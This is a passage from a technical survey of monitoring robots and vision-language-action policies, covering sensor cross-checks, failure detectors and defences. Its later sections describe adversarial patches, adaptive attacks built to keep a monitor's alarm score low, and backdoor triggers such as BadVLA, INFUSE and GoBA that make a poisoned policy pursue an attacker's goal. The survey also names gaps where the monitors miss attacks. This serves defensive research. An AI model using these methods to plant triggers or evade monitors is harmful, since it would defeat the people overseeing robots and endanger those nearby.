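$$\frac{\theta_m}{r} = \theta_l + \frac{\tau}{K_s}$$

Here *τ* is the torque passing through the transmission and *K*<sub>s</sub> is its stiffness. With an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 N·m per radian, a torque of 50 N·m twists the transmission by 0.005 radian. The shoulder encoder's drift of 0.125 radian is 25 times larger, so comparing this pair of sensors would reveal it.

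If the motor and joint encoders disagree, either one encoder is wrong or the gearbox has slipped, and the two readings alone can't show which. *Functional Safety Analysis and Design of Sensors in Robot Joint Drive System* (2022) adds a third reading from the Hall sensors that many motors already contain for starting up. These resolve only 3 degrees of motor rotation, but with the experiment's 161:1 gearbox, that is about 0.02 degrees at the joint. If the motor encoder disagrees with both the Hall sensors and the joint encoder, the motor encoder is faulty.

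The researchers tested this on a motor turning at 600 revolutions a minute. When they added a 20% random error to the motor encoder, the system calculated the motor's angle from the joint encoder, and the speed barely changed. In another test, they corrupted the joint encoder and, a second later, the Hall sensor. The system cut the motor's torque 38 ms after the second failure. An arm holding a load would also have to apply its brakes then. With only two encoders, the safe response to any mismatch is to stop the joint, unless one encoder has already failed its own check.

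A second sensor is much less useful for checking the first if it gets its zero point from the first. The first-generation da Vinci research robot, a surgical system adapted for laboratories, has a potentiometer beside each encoder and can stop if their readings differ by a large amount. But *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (2022) explains that the encoders measure only changes in angle, so the robot takes their starting values from the potentiometers at every power-up. If a potentiometer is off by a constant angle, the encoder reading has the same error, and comparing the two doesn't reveal it.

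*Model-Based Sensor Diagnostics for Robotic Manipulators* (2023) describes a joint with a spring between the gearbox and the arm, and a sensor that measures the spring's deflection. The deflection should account for the difference between the two encoders' angles, and the deflection multiplied by the spring's stiffness should match the torque calculated from the motor current. A fault in the spring sensor disrupts both relations, while a fault in the joint encoder disrupts only the first.

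### Wheels, gyroscopes and satellite positions

A wheeled base can calculate its heading from the difference between its wheel speeds, and a gyroscope measures turning directly. Mandve and Kant (2026), in *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots*, compared the two on a small two-wheeled robot, with an overhead camera as the reference. In one type of fast turn with a wheel in reverse, the average error of the wheel-based heading rose from 3.8 to 8.9 degrees as the approach speed rose from 45 to 65 cm/s, while the gyroscope's error stayed near 3 degrees. In gentler turns, the wheel-based error hardly changed.

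The wheels probably slipped, although the experiment did not measure slip. On the example robot, a heading error of 8.9 degrees would make the arm miss a cup 0.8 m away by about 12 cm, even with every encoder working.

During a fast turn, the wheel readings are less reliable than the gyroscope's. When the base is parked, the gyroscope is less reliable, because a small constant error adds up to a false rotation over several minutes. If the gyroscope reports a fast spin while the wheels are still, someone may be turning the robot by hand, or sound may be disturbing the gyroscope. If the robot's camera shows a motionless room, nobody is turning the robot.

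Readings from two sensors must cover the same period to be compared. Mandve and Kant first compared the final camera heading with a gyroscope value stored just before the turn ended, and the gyroscope appeared to be 15 to 18 degrees off. The error was about 3 degrees when measured over the whole movement.

Outdoor robots often have a satellite receiver, which accelerometers can check. If a parked robot's satellite position shifts by 10 m in 5 s, real movement would have required an acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s² at some point, and an accelerometer would have registered it. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that applies this idea to three smartphones by checking the residuals of a Kalman filter. Accelerometers are less reliable than the receiver over longer periods, because a constant error of 0.01 m/s² grows into a position error of 18 m in a minute.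 An attacker who fakes the satellite signal can exploit this by moving the false position slowly.

### Camera and lidar

*Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) describes a check against slow attacks for a small car that follows about 60 cm behind another. The camera and the lidar each estimate the distance to the car ahead and its sideways offset. The monitor subtracts one sensor's estimates from the other's and adds up the differences with CUSUM.

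In one test, the researchers fed the car false camera images in which the line on the floor and the car ahead gradually shifted to the left. SAVIOR, the group's earlier detector, reached less than 20% of the level that triggers its alarm. The comparison with the lidar, which tolerated a difference of 10 cm, raised an alarm. That tolerance would be too coarse for the cup task, where a 10 cm error makes the hand miss.

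The comparison detects slow-moving false images that SAVIOR misses, but SAVIOR is quicker to detect fast-moving ones. When the false image moved 5 pixels per frame, the comparison took 6.1 s to detect it, and at 100 pixels per frame it took 0.17 s. SAVIOR detected nothing below 70 pixels per frame, but above that it needed less than 0.1 s. The comparison used about 5% of the processor's time, so the car could run both.

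Their car halts whenever either detector raises an alarm, because with only two sensors it can't reject a false alarm by majority vote. The surroundings sometimes indicate which sensor to distrust, since lidar often misses glass and cameras fail in glare or darkness. With more sensors, a robot can respond in stages. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car that runs in a degraded mode if either its satellite position or its lidar disagrees badly with the expected values, and makes an emergency stop if both do.

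Quinonez and colleagues acknowledge that their check would miss a slow attack that shifts both sensors in the same way. The check also assumes that each sensor is working within its normal range, so a sudden change in the light could cause a false alarm.

### Neighbouring robots

Robots in a group can check one another's positions. Suppose robots A and B report positions 5 m apart, but a radio sensor measures 8 m between them. One position is wrong, and the two robots alone can't tell which. If robots C and D measure distances that fit B's position but not A's, then A's position is suspect.

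*Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into an algorithm that looks for the fewest position errors that would explain all the measured distances. In simulations of 20 drones, 6 of them with false satellite positions, it could estimate each drone's error. With noisy distance measurements and an unsuitable setting, however, the estimates grew without limit. The researchers also flew four real drones alongside three simulated ones and gave one of each kind a false position. The monitor detected both, but the test used distances calculated from motion-capture data instead of measurements from real radio sensors.

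The method assumes that few robots are affected. If an attacker shifts most of them by the same amount, the method flags the healthy ones because they are the smaller group. If the attacker shifts all of them together, the distances between them stay correct and the method detects nothing. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies this last case in simulation and finds that each drone's own sensors can reveal the attack. A monitor on the Kalman filter's position residuals detected shared drifts as slow as 2 cm/s in all 20 attack runs, at a threshold that 5% of normal runs exceeded. With 20 runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%.

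### Where the arm is and where the VLA sees it

A monitor can also check the arm's joint angles against its camera image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses this check to defend against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to make a model misread a scene. A patch designed using a public VLA may also work on models that others have adapted from that VLA for different tasks.

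Wang and colleagues found that such patches distort the way the model represents the robot itself. Some patches produce features like those of a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one. A patch can't change the joint angles, so the check compares them with what the model perceives:

1. The joint angles and the manufacturer's 3D model give the positions of points on the wrist, palm and gripper. The camera calibration converts these into positions in the image.
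2. The VLA's visual encoder divides the image into a grid of cells and describes each with a list of numbers, its features. Every cell that contains a projected point belongs to the expected robot region.
3. From normal training images, the method learns the average and spread of the features in robot cells and in background cells.
4. During operation, it measures how closely each cell's features fit either group. The difference is the cell's robot-likeness.
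5. It converts the robot-likeness of all cells into weights that add up to 1, then calculates how far the weight lies from the expected region.

For a cell *k* with features *z*<sub>k</sub>, the distance to a group with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* is

$$D(z_k) = (z_k-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z_k-\mu)$$

With *D*<sub>R</sub> for the robot group, *D*<sub>B</sub> for the background group and a constant *T* that sets how sharply the weights concentrate, the weight of the cell is

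$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{R_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/T}}, \qquad R_k = D_B(z_k) - D_R(z_k)$$

The alarm score is

$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \min_{j\,\in\,\text{robot region}} \lVert p_k - p_j\rVert^2}$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the centre of cell *k*. Each cell contributes its squared distance to the nearest cell of the expected region, multiplied by its weight. If 90% of the weight lies inside the region and 10% lies on a patch 8 cells away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells. If only 1% strays that far, the score is 0.8.

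After an alarm, the defence finds the cells outside the robot region that raise the score most. It makes the model ignore more and more of them until the score falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a set limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, in four groups of simulated tasks. They designed the patches on one group and used them on all four. They also tested an image with an extra, phantom robot arm. The table gives detection as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All figures are averages over the four groups, and success rates are rounded.

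| Model and attack | Best earlier defence | Visual-proprioceptive check | Task success without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | Deep kNN, 0.990 | 0.992 | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS | Deep kNN, 0.979 | 0.999 | 0% | 63% |
| OpenVLA, UMA | Jedi, 0.984 | 0.999 | 0% | 61% |
| OpenVLA, UADA | Deep kNN, 0.952 | 0.998 | 0% | 64% |
| OpenVLA, UPA | Deep kNN, 0.972 | 0.990 | 5% | 62% |
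| OpenVLA, TMA | Jedi, 0.983 | 0.998 | 0% | 65% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | Deep kNN, 0.994 | 0.995 | 0% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | Deep kNN, 0.781 | 0.974 | 4% | 60% |
| OpenVLA, no attack | | | 68% | 68% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | Deep kNN and LGS, 1.000 | 0.998 | 21% | 89% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | Deep kNN, 0.998 | 0.986 | 76% | 92% |
| π0, EDPA | Deep kNN, 1.000 | 0.998 | 82% | 92% |
| π0, phantom arm | Deep kNN, 0.713 | 0.950 | 45% | 83% |
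| π0, no attack | | | 92% | 92% |

Deep kNN, which looks for unfamiliar images, did slightly better than the new check against the three patches on π0. The new check's clearest advantage is against the phantom arm, which looks natural. The other four earlier defences (Feature Squeezing, ARMOR, Jedi and LGS) scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on that attack.

The researchers set the alarm threshold without using any attacks. They added random noise patches to normal images and chose a threshold at which at most 5% of the patched images raised an alarm. The check caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal images. The example robot processes 7,200 sets of images an hour, so at these rates a single camera would cause roughly 65 to 120 false alarms an hour, which is too many to justify stopping the arm on one high score.

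Wang and colleagues also ran OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the check detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16.

The researchers tried to defeat their own method with two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA. One aimed to keep the robot's features intact, and the other to keep the alarm score low. When these aims had little weight, the patches did harm, but the one that targeted the score was still detected. When the aims had a lot of weight, the patches did little more harm than random noise. These results are encouraging, but both attacks were variants of UADA tested on one group of tasks, and a different kind of attack might do better.

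### What the visual-proprioceptive check misses

The method assumes that the joint readings are correct. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can target a VLA's joint readings as well as its images. A false joint angle would move the expected region away from the arm and raise the score, but the defence would treat the camera as the faulty sensor. It could then make the model ignore the part of the image that shows the real arm. If the joint readings might be false, the monitor should raise the alarm without altering the image.

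The calibration must also be correct. When Wang and colleagues simulated a camera knocked out of place, the score separated moved from unmoved cameras with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 for a 3-degree shift and about 0.95 for a 5-degree shift. Either a patch or a loose camera bracket can therefore trigger the same alarm.

The arm has to be in view, because if no projected point falls inside the image, there is no expected region and the formula is undefined. If a person stands between the camera and the arm, the score may rise even though nothing is wrong with the robot or the model.

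The grid is too coarse to detect small errors. If the image covers 1.7 m at the arm's distance and the image encoder divides it into 16 columns, each cell is about 11 cm wide. The shoulder encoder's drift would move the hand by roughly one cell, and the score might barely change. Tracking a printed marker on the wrist in the full 640-pixel-wide image would be far more sensitive, because each pixel covers less than 3 mm. Mandve and Kant tracked their robot with such a marker, and its position at rest was off by 0.30 cm on average.

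Weight inside the expected region adds nothing to the score, so a patch stuck to the gripper could escape detection. The patch placement tests started one cell away from the robot, where the AUROC was still at least 0.90.

The most important gap is that the method doesn't check the target object. An attacker could alter the cup's appearance, or place a picture of a cup 10 cm to one side, without affecting how the model sees the arm. The score would stay normal while the hand went to the wrong place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop such attacks, though they expect these attacks to transfer less easily between tasks. The method also can't detect the VLA's own mistake with the reflection.

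Two cameras can sometimes show that a robot has mistaken a reflection or a printed picture for a cup, if separate software locates the cup in both images. A reflection in a flat mirror appears to be behind the glass, where no cup can stand, and a printed picture lies flat on a surface.

### Unfamiliar images

Detectors of unfamiliar images need only one sensor. Deep kNN, for example, compares the features of a new image with those of stored normal images and raises an alarm if the new features are far from even the nearest stored ones.

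Robots can cope better with images that look wrong than with ordinary images that are out of date. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models in simulation. They normally succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs, and in 81% to 93% with part or all of the target object masked in the images. When one camera showed delayed, frozen or replayed images, success fell to between 17% and 35%. Each stale image was an ordinary view of the scene, so a detector that judges one image at a time would have missed the fault.

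High success with a masked object does not prove that the models are safe, because they may have memorised where the object usually stands. A model that has done so will miss a cup that someone has moved.

A robot can also complete its task while moving unsafely. In tests on a real arm, Suh and colleagues blacked out the camera that views the whole scene, and π0.5 still completed 9 of 10 trials. In two of those nine, the arm touched something it was not supposed to touch.

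## Detecting failure and tampering in a learned policy

The checks on commands, torques and sensors can all pass while the VLA reaches for the cup's reflection, or closes the fingers beside the cup and carries nothing to the shelf. To catch such errors, a monitor has to use the learned policy's action chunks, internal states and input images.

Monitors for learned policies detect failure in four main ways. Some measure how far a run departs from successful ones, and some measure how much the policy's proposed actions disagree with one another. Others use a small classifier trained on the policy's internal states, or apply a separate vision-language model to video of the run.

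Many of the tests report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run, or on none, scores 0.5.

### Distance from successful runs

The simplest version records the policy's internal state, or embedding, at every step of many successful runs. An embedding is a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to an action. The monitor raises an alarm when a new embedding is too far from the average of the recorded ones, allowing for their normal spread. This distance is called the Mahalanobis distance, and the visual-proprioceptive check also uses it to sort image cells.

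Other versions differ only in how they measure unfamiliarity. One looks for the nearest stored neighbours, as Deep kNN does. Another, RND, trains a network on normal data to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on inputs unlike the training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input.

None of these versions needs examples of failure, but they may raise false alarms because a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a test in which two simulated arms had to close boxes of sizes that the policy had not met in training. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs, and three monitors that compared image features with those of successful runs raised an alarm on every one of those successes.

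New tasks cause the same problem. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 0.670 on tasks covered by its reference data and 0.513, little better than guessing, on tasks that were not. That test used OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. A nearest-neighbour method fell from 0.758 to 0.639. On another benchmark, however, the nearest-neighbour method did better on unseen tasks (0.704) than on seen ones (0.535). A builder who often adds tasks should still expect to collect new successful runs for each one.

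### Disagreement between proposed actions

A monitor can also sample several chunks from the policy for one observation, using new random numbers each time, and measure how much they differ. A wide spread may mean that the policy is uncertain or that the task has several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In Agia's box-closing tests, a monitor based on this spread caught only 26% of failures.

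STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, compares successive sets of proposals instead. It works in four steps:

1. The policy generates a batch of chunks from the current observation. The robot executes the first part of one chunk.
2. The policy generates another batch from the next observation. The old and new batches both cover a short stretch of future time.
3. The monitor measures the statistical distance between the two batches over that shared stretch.
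4. It adds the distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

With *P*<sub>i</sub> as the batch at query *i* and *D* as the statistical distance, the total after *n* queries is

$$\eta_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D(P_{i-1}, P_i)$$

The distance is small if half of the proposals pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right at both queries, even though two individual chunks could differ greatly. It is large if nearly all go left at one query and nearly all go right at the next.

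Unlike the CUSUM statistic, this total never falls, so a slow but healthy run can exceed the threshold just by lasting longer than the successful runs used to set it.

The example robot could not use STAC in its current configuration because it executes all 25 targets of each chunk, so successive chunks never overlap in time. The builder would have to lengthen the chunks to, say, 40 targets and execute only the first 25, which would leave 15 overlapping targets, or 0.3 s, to compare.

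In Agia's 2024 experiments, STAC classified 96% of the box-closing runs correctly. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing. A VLA that reaches steadily for a reflection would fail this way.

STAC did much worse in newer tests on VLAs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured its balanced accuracy at 0.578 on π0 and 0.554 on π0.5. Each check took 224 ms, compared with 67 ms for running π0.5 alone, because the policy had to generate many extra chunks. The detectors for drones and cars also did worse in later papers than in the papers that introduced them.

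### Classifiers on the policy's internal states

A VLA already computes internal states that contain information about the scene, the instruction and the planned action. A small classifier can learn from past runs which patterns in these states precede failure.

The difficulty is labelling, because people can easily say whether a whole run succeeded but take much longer to mark the moment it went wrong. SAFE, a detector from 2025, avoids that work by giving every step the label of its run. If a robot picks up a cup correctly and then drops it, SAFE also labels the correct pick-up a failure in the training data. One version of SAFE, which uses a simple neural network (an MLP), gives later steps more weight, but the weights follow a fixed schedule regardless of what happened in the run.

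*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also uses only whole-run labels but doesn't assume that every step of a failed run was bad. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, takes the VLA's internal states as input and gives each step a failure score *s* between 0 and 1. Two training losses shape the scores.

The inter-trajectory loss compares a failed run with a successful one. The highest score in the failed run should exceed the highest score in the successful run by a margin *m*<sub>r</sub>:

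$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\!\big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big)$$

With a margin of 1.0, a peak of 0.7 in the failed run and a peak of 0.3 in the successful one, the loss is 0.6. Training reduces the loss by raising the failed run's peak and lowering the successful run's. The loss doesn't specify where in the failed run the peak should be, so the network has to learn which steps distinguish failures from successes, including successes with a brief hesitation.

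The intra-trajectory loss works within each failed run. It takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure. The average score from then on should exceed the average before it by a margin *m*<sub>o</sub>:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \max\!\big(0,\; m_o - \bar s_{\text{after}} + \bar s_{\text{before}}\big)$$

With a margin of 0.5 and average scores of 0.6 after the sharpest rise and 0.2 before it, the loss is 0.1. This loss is useful only in combination with the inter-trajectory loss, because the sharpest rise means nothing until that loss has given the scores meaning. With OpenVLA, this loss alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.825 for the inter-trajectory loss alone and 0.843 for the two together. The same network trained with every step given its run's label scored about 19 percentage points lower than the full method.

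The 0.843 figure is an average over seen and unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. The general vision-language model described earlier, which was too slow to prevent a collision, reached only 0.712 and took 2.343 s a step, compared with 0.001 s for Hide-and-Seek.

Tests of the method also included a real xArm 6 arm running π0.5. The table gives balanced accuracy for two sets of tasks, with LogpZO as an example of a distance method.

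| Tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE (MLP version) | LogpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube tasks, seen in training | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.699 |
| Cube tasks, unseen | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.660 |
| Kitchen tasks, seen in training | 0.968 | 0.784 | 0.895 |
| Kitchen tasks, unseen | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.837 |

SAFE did slightly better on the cube tasks it had trained on, but Hide-and-Seek kept more of its accuracy on new ones.

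These accuracies come with many false alarms. The researchers set the thresholds by conformal calibration (covered in the next section) to allow alarms on 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, and averaged the results. If the example robot shelved 120 cups an hour, those settings would allow 18 to 30 false alarms an hour. At that rate, an alarm could reasonably make the arm slow down or look again, but not call a person every time.

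The labels also limit what the classifier can learn. If the arm brushes against someone's sleeve and then puts the cup on the shelf, a person labelling runs by outcome will mark the run a success. The classifier then learns that the contact was normal. Builders who care about such events have to label them as failures.

### Reading progress from the policy

Failures are hard to collect, especially from a robot that usually works. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor on successful runs only. It labels each step with the fraction of the run remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, which requires no human judgement. It then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in one of the VLA's internal layers, to predict that fraction.

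During operation, the monitor compares the probe's prediction with the share that should remain at that time. If successful runs last *μ* seconds on average and the probe predicts *ζ* after *t* seconds, the score is

$$s = \zeta - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If shelving the cup normally takes 10 s, 0.4 of the task should remain after 6 s. If the probe predicts that 0.7 remains, the score is 0.3 and the policy is about 3 s behind. Negative scores, which mean the robot is ahead of schedule, never raise an alarm.

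Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. They compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates task progress from video. AUROC is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

| Monitor | Failed runs used in training | AUROC | AUROC on unseen tasks | Failures caught with 5% false alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the run |
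|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | None | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE, MLP version | 300 | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 300 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 300 | 0.922 | Not tested | 72% | 0.56 |

The probe takes 0.026 ms per check, so it adds negligible computation. It misses about a third of failures at this false alarm rate, and it had flagged only 19% of failures by the middle of the run.

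Tests on a real Franka arm, with 20 runs per task, gave uneven results. When the probe was trained on all six tasks, its per-step AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26, far worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the VLA's internal states. Yet probes trained only on other tasks averaged 0.84 on the same task, so single-task figures are unreliable with so few runs.

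The method also depends on timing. If the arm pauses because someone is standing in front of the shelf, it falls behind schedule without having failed, so the monitor should stop its clock during such pauses. The monitor may also miss a failure when the policy is confidently wrong. If the VLA's internal states advance from "reaching" to "carrying" after the fingers close on nothing, the probe would show normal progress, though the arm's torque during the lift could still reveal the error.

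### Predicting the result of a planned action

A monitor that checks only the current scene can't raise an alarm until something already looks wrong. ReAP, a system by Liu, Qing and colleagues, also checks the chunk of actions the robot is about to execute.

The detector turns the camera images into a short list of numbers and calculates a risk from them. It is trained on successful and failed runs, each labeled only by its outcome. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so early frames of a failed run that still look normal get lower targets than later ones.

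A predictor then takes the same list of numbers and the proposed actions, and estimates the list after the robot has executed those actions. The detector's final stage converts this estimate into a future risk. The system raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk passes its threshold.

On the example robot, the predictor could compare a chunk that lowers the hand onto the cup with one that lowers it beside the cup. The images would be the same for both chunks when the check runs, but the predicted results would differ.

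Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor used the actions. On a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alarms, it scored 0.683 with the correct action chunks and 0.618 with chunks from another run of the same task. A predictor trained without actions scored 0.520.

The combined system had the best score on this measure in all four simulated comparisons, but not always the best balanced accuracy. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its balanced accuracy was 0.770, compared with 0.808 for FIPER, which combines signals of unfamiliar images and uncertain actions. ReAP raised alarms earlier, after an average of 33% of a failed run compared with 81% for FIPER, counting missed failures as 100%. On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.900 for stacking plates and 0.800 for picking up cubes.

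The detector takes 9.7 ms, and the predictor adds about 14 ms to each run of the policy. The example robot produces a chunk every 500 ms, so it could hold each chunk until the prediction is ready. In the published robot tests, the system only recorded its alarms, so the tests don't show whether holding chunks back would have prevented the failures.

If most failures occur in a few difficult tasks, a monitor can learn to recognise those tasks and raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong. Measures that reward early alarms can then give it a high score, so builders should also calculate the results for each task separately.

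### Watching the video

A separate vision-language model can detect failures from the robot's camera images without access to the policy. Agia gave GPT-4o a description of the task, the images so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and prompted it to reason about the robot's progress before answering "ok" or "failure". In the box-closing tests, GPT-4o labeled every run a failure when given only a single image. When given the video, it passed 91% of successful runs and caught 77% of failures.

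Agia's system Sentinel, described earlier, combines a fast statistical check, STAC, with a slower language model and raises an alarm if either part does. In tests on failures that mostly involved a lack of progress, it caught 93%, compared with 44% for STAC alone, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm on 1 of 10 successful runs.

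General models are slow, however, and are not trained to follow a particular robot's work. At Siemens, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) adapted a 4-billion-parameter model in *RoboMonitor*. They first trained it on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings from 12 tasks. The model learned to predict what the cameras would show after a series of commands, to infer the commands from the change in the images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. This taught it how robot actions change a scene, without anyone having to mark failures.

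The model was then trained on a smaller set of runs in which people had marked the current phase of the task, any failure and the moment of completion. For the cup task, the phases could be picking up, carrying and placing. During operation, the model needs only the camera images and the instruction, and each check takes 180 to 200 ms.

A monitor that identifies the phase can also flicker between phases, which would cause errors in any program that relies on it. Training a comparable model with a label at every step, and penalising disagreement between its predictions for overlapping stretches of video, reduced false phase changes from 15.2% to 5.0%.

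With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time but detected failures poorly. Its average precision, which summarises how well the highest failure scores pick out real failures, was 45.9%, compared with 59.4% for Robometer trained on the same runs. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor's average precision rose to 72.0%, slightly above Robometer's 67.7%. Recognising a phase evidently takes fewer examples than recognising the many ways it can go wrong.

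Ajith and colleagues also connected the monitor to two real arms that packed reels into a tote. Over 40 trials it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them by itself. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a true rate as high as about 7% per trial.

### What each monitor needs

The table compares typical examples. The times come from different graphics cards and are only a rough guide.

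| Monitor | Failed runs for training | Access to the policy | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (LogpZO) | None | Internal states | 0.17 ms |
| STAC | None | Many extra chunks | About 157 ms |
| SAFE, MLP version | Yes, with whole-run labels | Internal states | 0.12 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes, with whole-run labels | Internal states | 1 ms |
| Progress probe | None | Internal states | 0.026 ms |
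| ReAP | Yes, with whole-run labels | Planned actions | 10 ms for the detector, 14 ms for the predictor |
| RoboMonitor | Yes, with phases and failures marked | None | 180 to 200 ms |
| General vision-language model | None | None | 2,343 ms |

A builder who runs an open VLA can read its internal states, but the supplier of a closed one may not expose them. Retraining the VLA also changes these states, so the builder has to refit any monitor that relies on them after every update. A monitor that uses only cameras avoids both problems.

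Detection delay limits even the fastest of these monitors to errors that develop over seconds, so the safety controller has to handle faster ones.

On the example robot, a progress probe is the obvious starting point because it needs only successful runs, which the builder will have first. As failures accumulate in the log, the builder can add a classifier like Hide-and-Seek. A camera-only monitor could run on a separate computer that receives images directly from the cameras.

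### Detecting a backdoor

Failure detectors learn from accidental failures, but a backdoor may make the policy pursue the wrong goal competently. If a trigger makes the VLA put the cup in the bin, the robot's motion can be as smooth and purposeful as in any successful run.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two published backdoor attacks on OpenVLA. The poisoned models succeeded in 93% to 99% of simulated runs without the trigger and in none with it. One of the attacks, INFUSE, places the backdoor in parts of the network that later training hardly changes, so it survives when a customer trains the model further on clean data.

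The defence, also called TrustVLA, requires access to the model's internal states and a small set of clean runs, but no example of the trigger. It relies on a pattern that Fu and colleagues found with both attacks. At each layer of the network, they calculate an uncertainty *U* for every cell of the image:

$$U = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

Here *V* is the number of entries in the model's vocabulary and *E* is the total evidence that the cell's internal state provides for those entries. In a normal scene, *U* varies from cell to cell. A trigger adds similar evidence everywhere, which flattens the differences. If *E* normally ranges from *V* to 3*V*, then *U* ranges from 0.33 to 0.20. If the trigger adds 10*V* to every cell, the range shrinks to between 0.077 and 0.067. (The values of *E* are illustrative.)

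TrustVLA then works as follows:

1. It combines the flattening with two other signs, unusually strong evidence and unusual variation in the earliest layer, into one score. If the score stays within the range of clean runs, the policy continues as normal.
2. If the score is too high, it looks for image cells that receive much more of the network's attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole.
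3. It masks small groups of these cells, up to 16 of 256, and recalculates the score. A group counts as the trigger only if hiding it brings the score back to normal.
4. It fills in that part of the image from its surroundings and runs the policy on the repaired image. If no group passes the test, it reports the threat and the robot should stop.

The masking step matters because attention alone would also pick out the cup, which is supposed to attract it.

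In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs triggered by the BadVLA attack and all 2,000 triggered by INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. Repairing the images restored the success rate to 84.0–97.6%, depending on the tasks. Two common general defences, compressing the images and adding noise to them, each left the success rate at zero.

A physical test gave less complete recovery. The trigger was a purple wooden block on the table, and the policy was a poisoned π0.5.

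| Task on the real arm | Successes without the trigger | With the trigger | With the trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stack blocks on a plate | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

TrustVLA added an average of 6 to 21 ms to each policy run without a trigger and 16 to 50 ms to each run with one. The policy itself took a little over 100 ms. The search for the trigger ran on only 3% to 8% of the triggered queries, so each search must have taken roughly 0.4 s to raise the average that much, which is most of the time between two chunks on the example robot. The arm should hold still until the search ends.

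Avoiding false alarms also requires enough clean data. In a separate test on recorded internal states, a threshold based on 5 clean samples produced false alarms on 17.2% of clean inputs, while a threshold based on 40 produced them on 2.5%.

TrustVLA looks for a small visible trigger. It can't repair an image when the trigger is a colour filter over the whole scene or an object that the task needs. Fu and colleagues don't claim that it detects triggers outside the images, so the backdoor described earlier, which depends on the arm's starting posture, would be outside its scope.

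### Backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

New tasks make backdoors, like failures, harder to detect because both a new task and a trigger change the policy's internal states. *TMT* (2026) describes a two-part detector for this case that learns only from runs without a trigger.

One part of the detector learns what the model's inputs normally look like after the model converts them to lists of numbers, taking the previous input into account. The other part learns how these lists normally change from one layer of the network to the next. A triggered input may look fairly ordinary at first and then develop unusually inside the network. The detector raises an alarm if the error from either part is too large.

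The researchers trained it on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the others, against three attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch in the image | The task fails | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | A physical box in the scene | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
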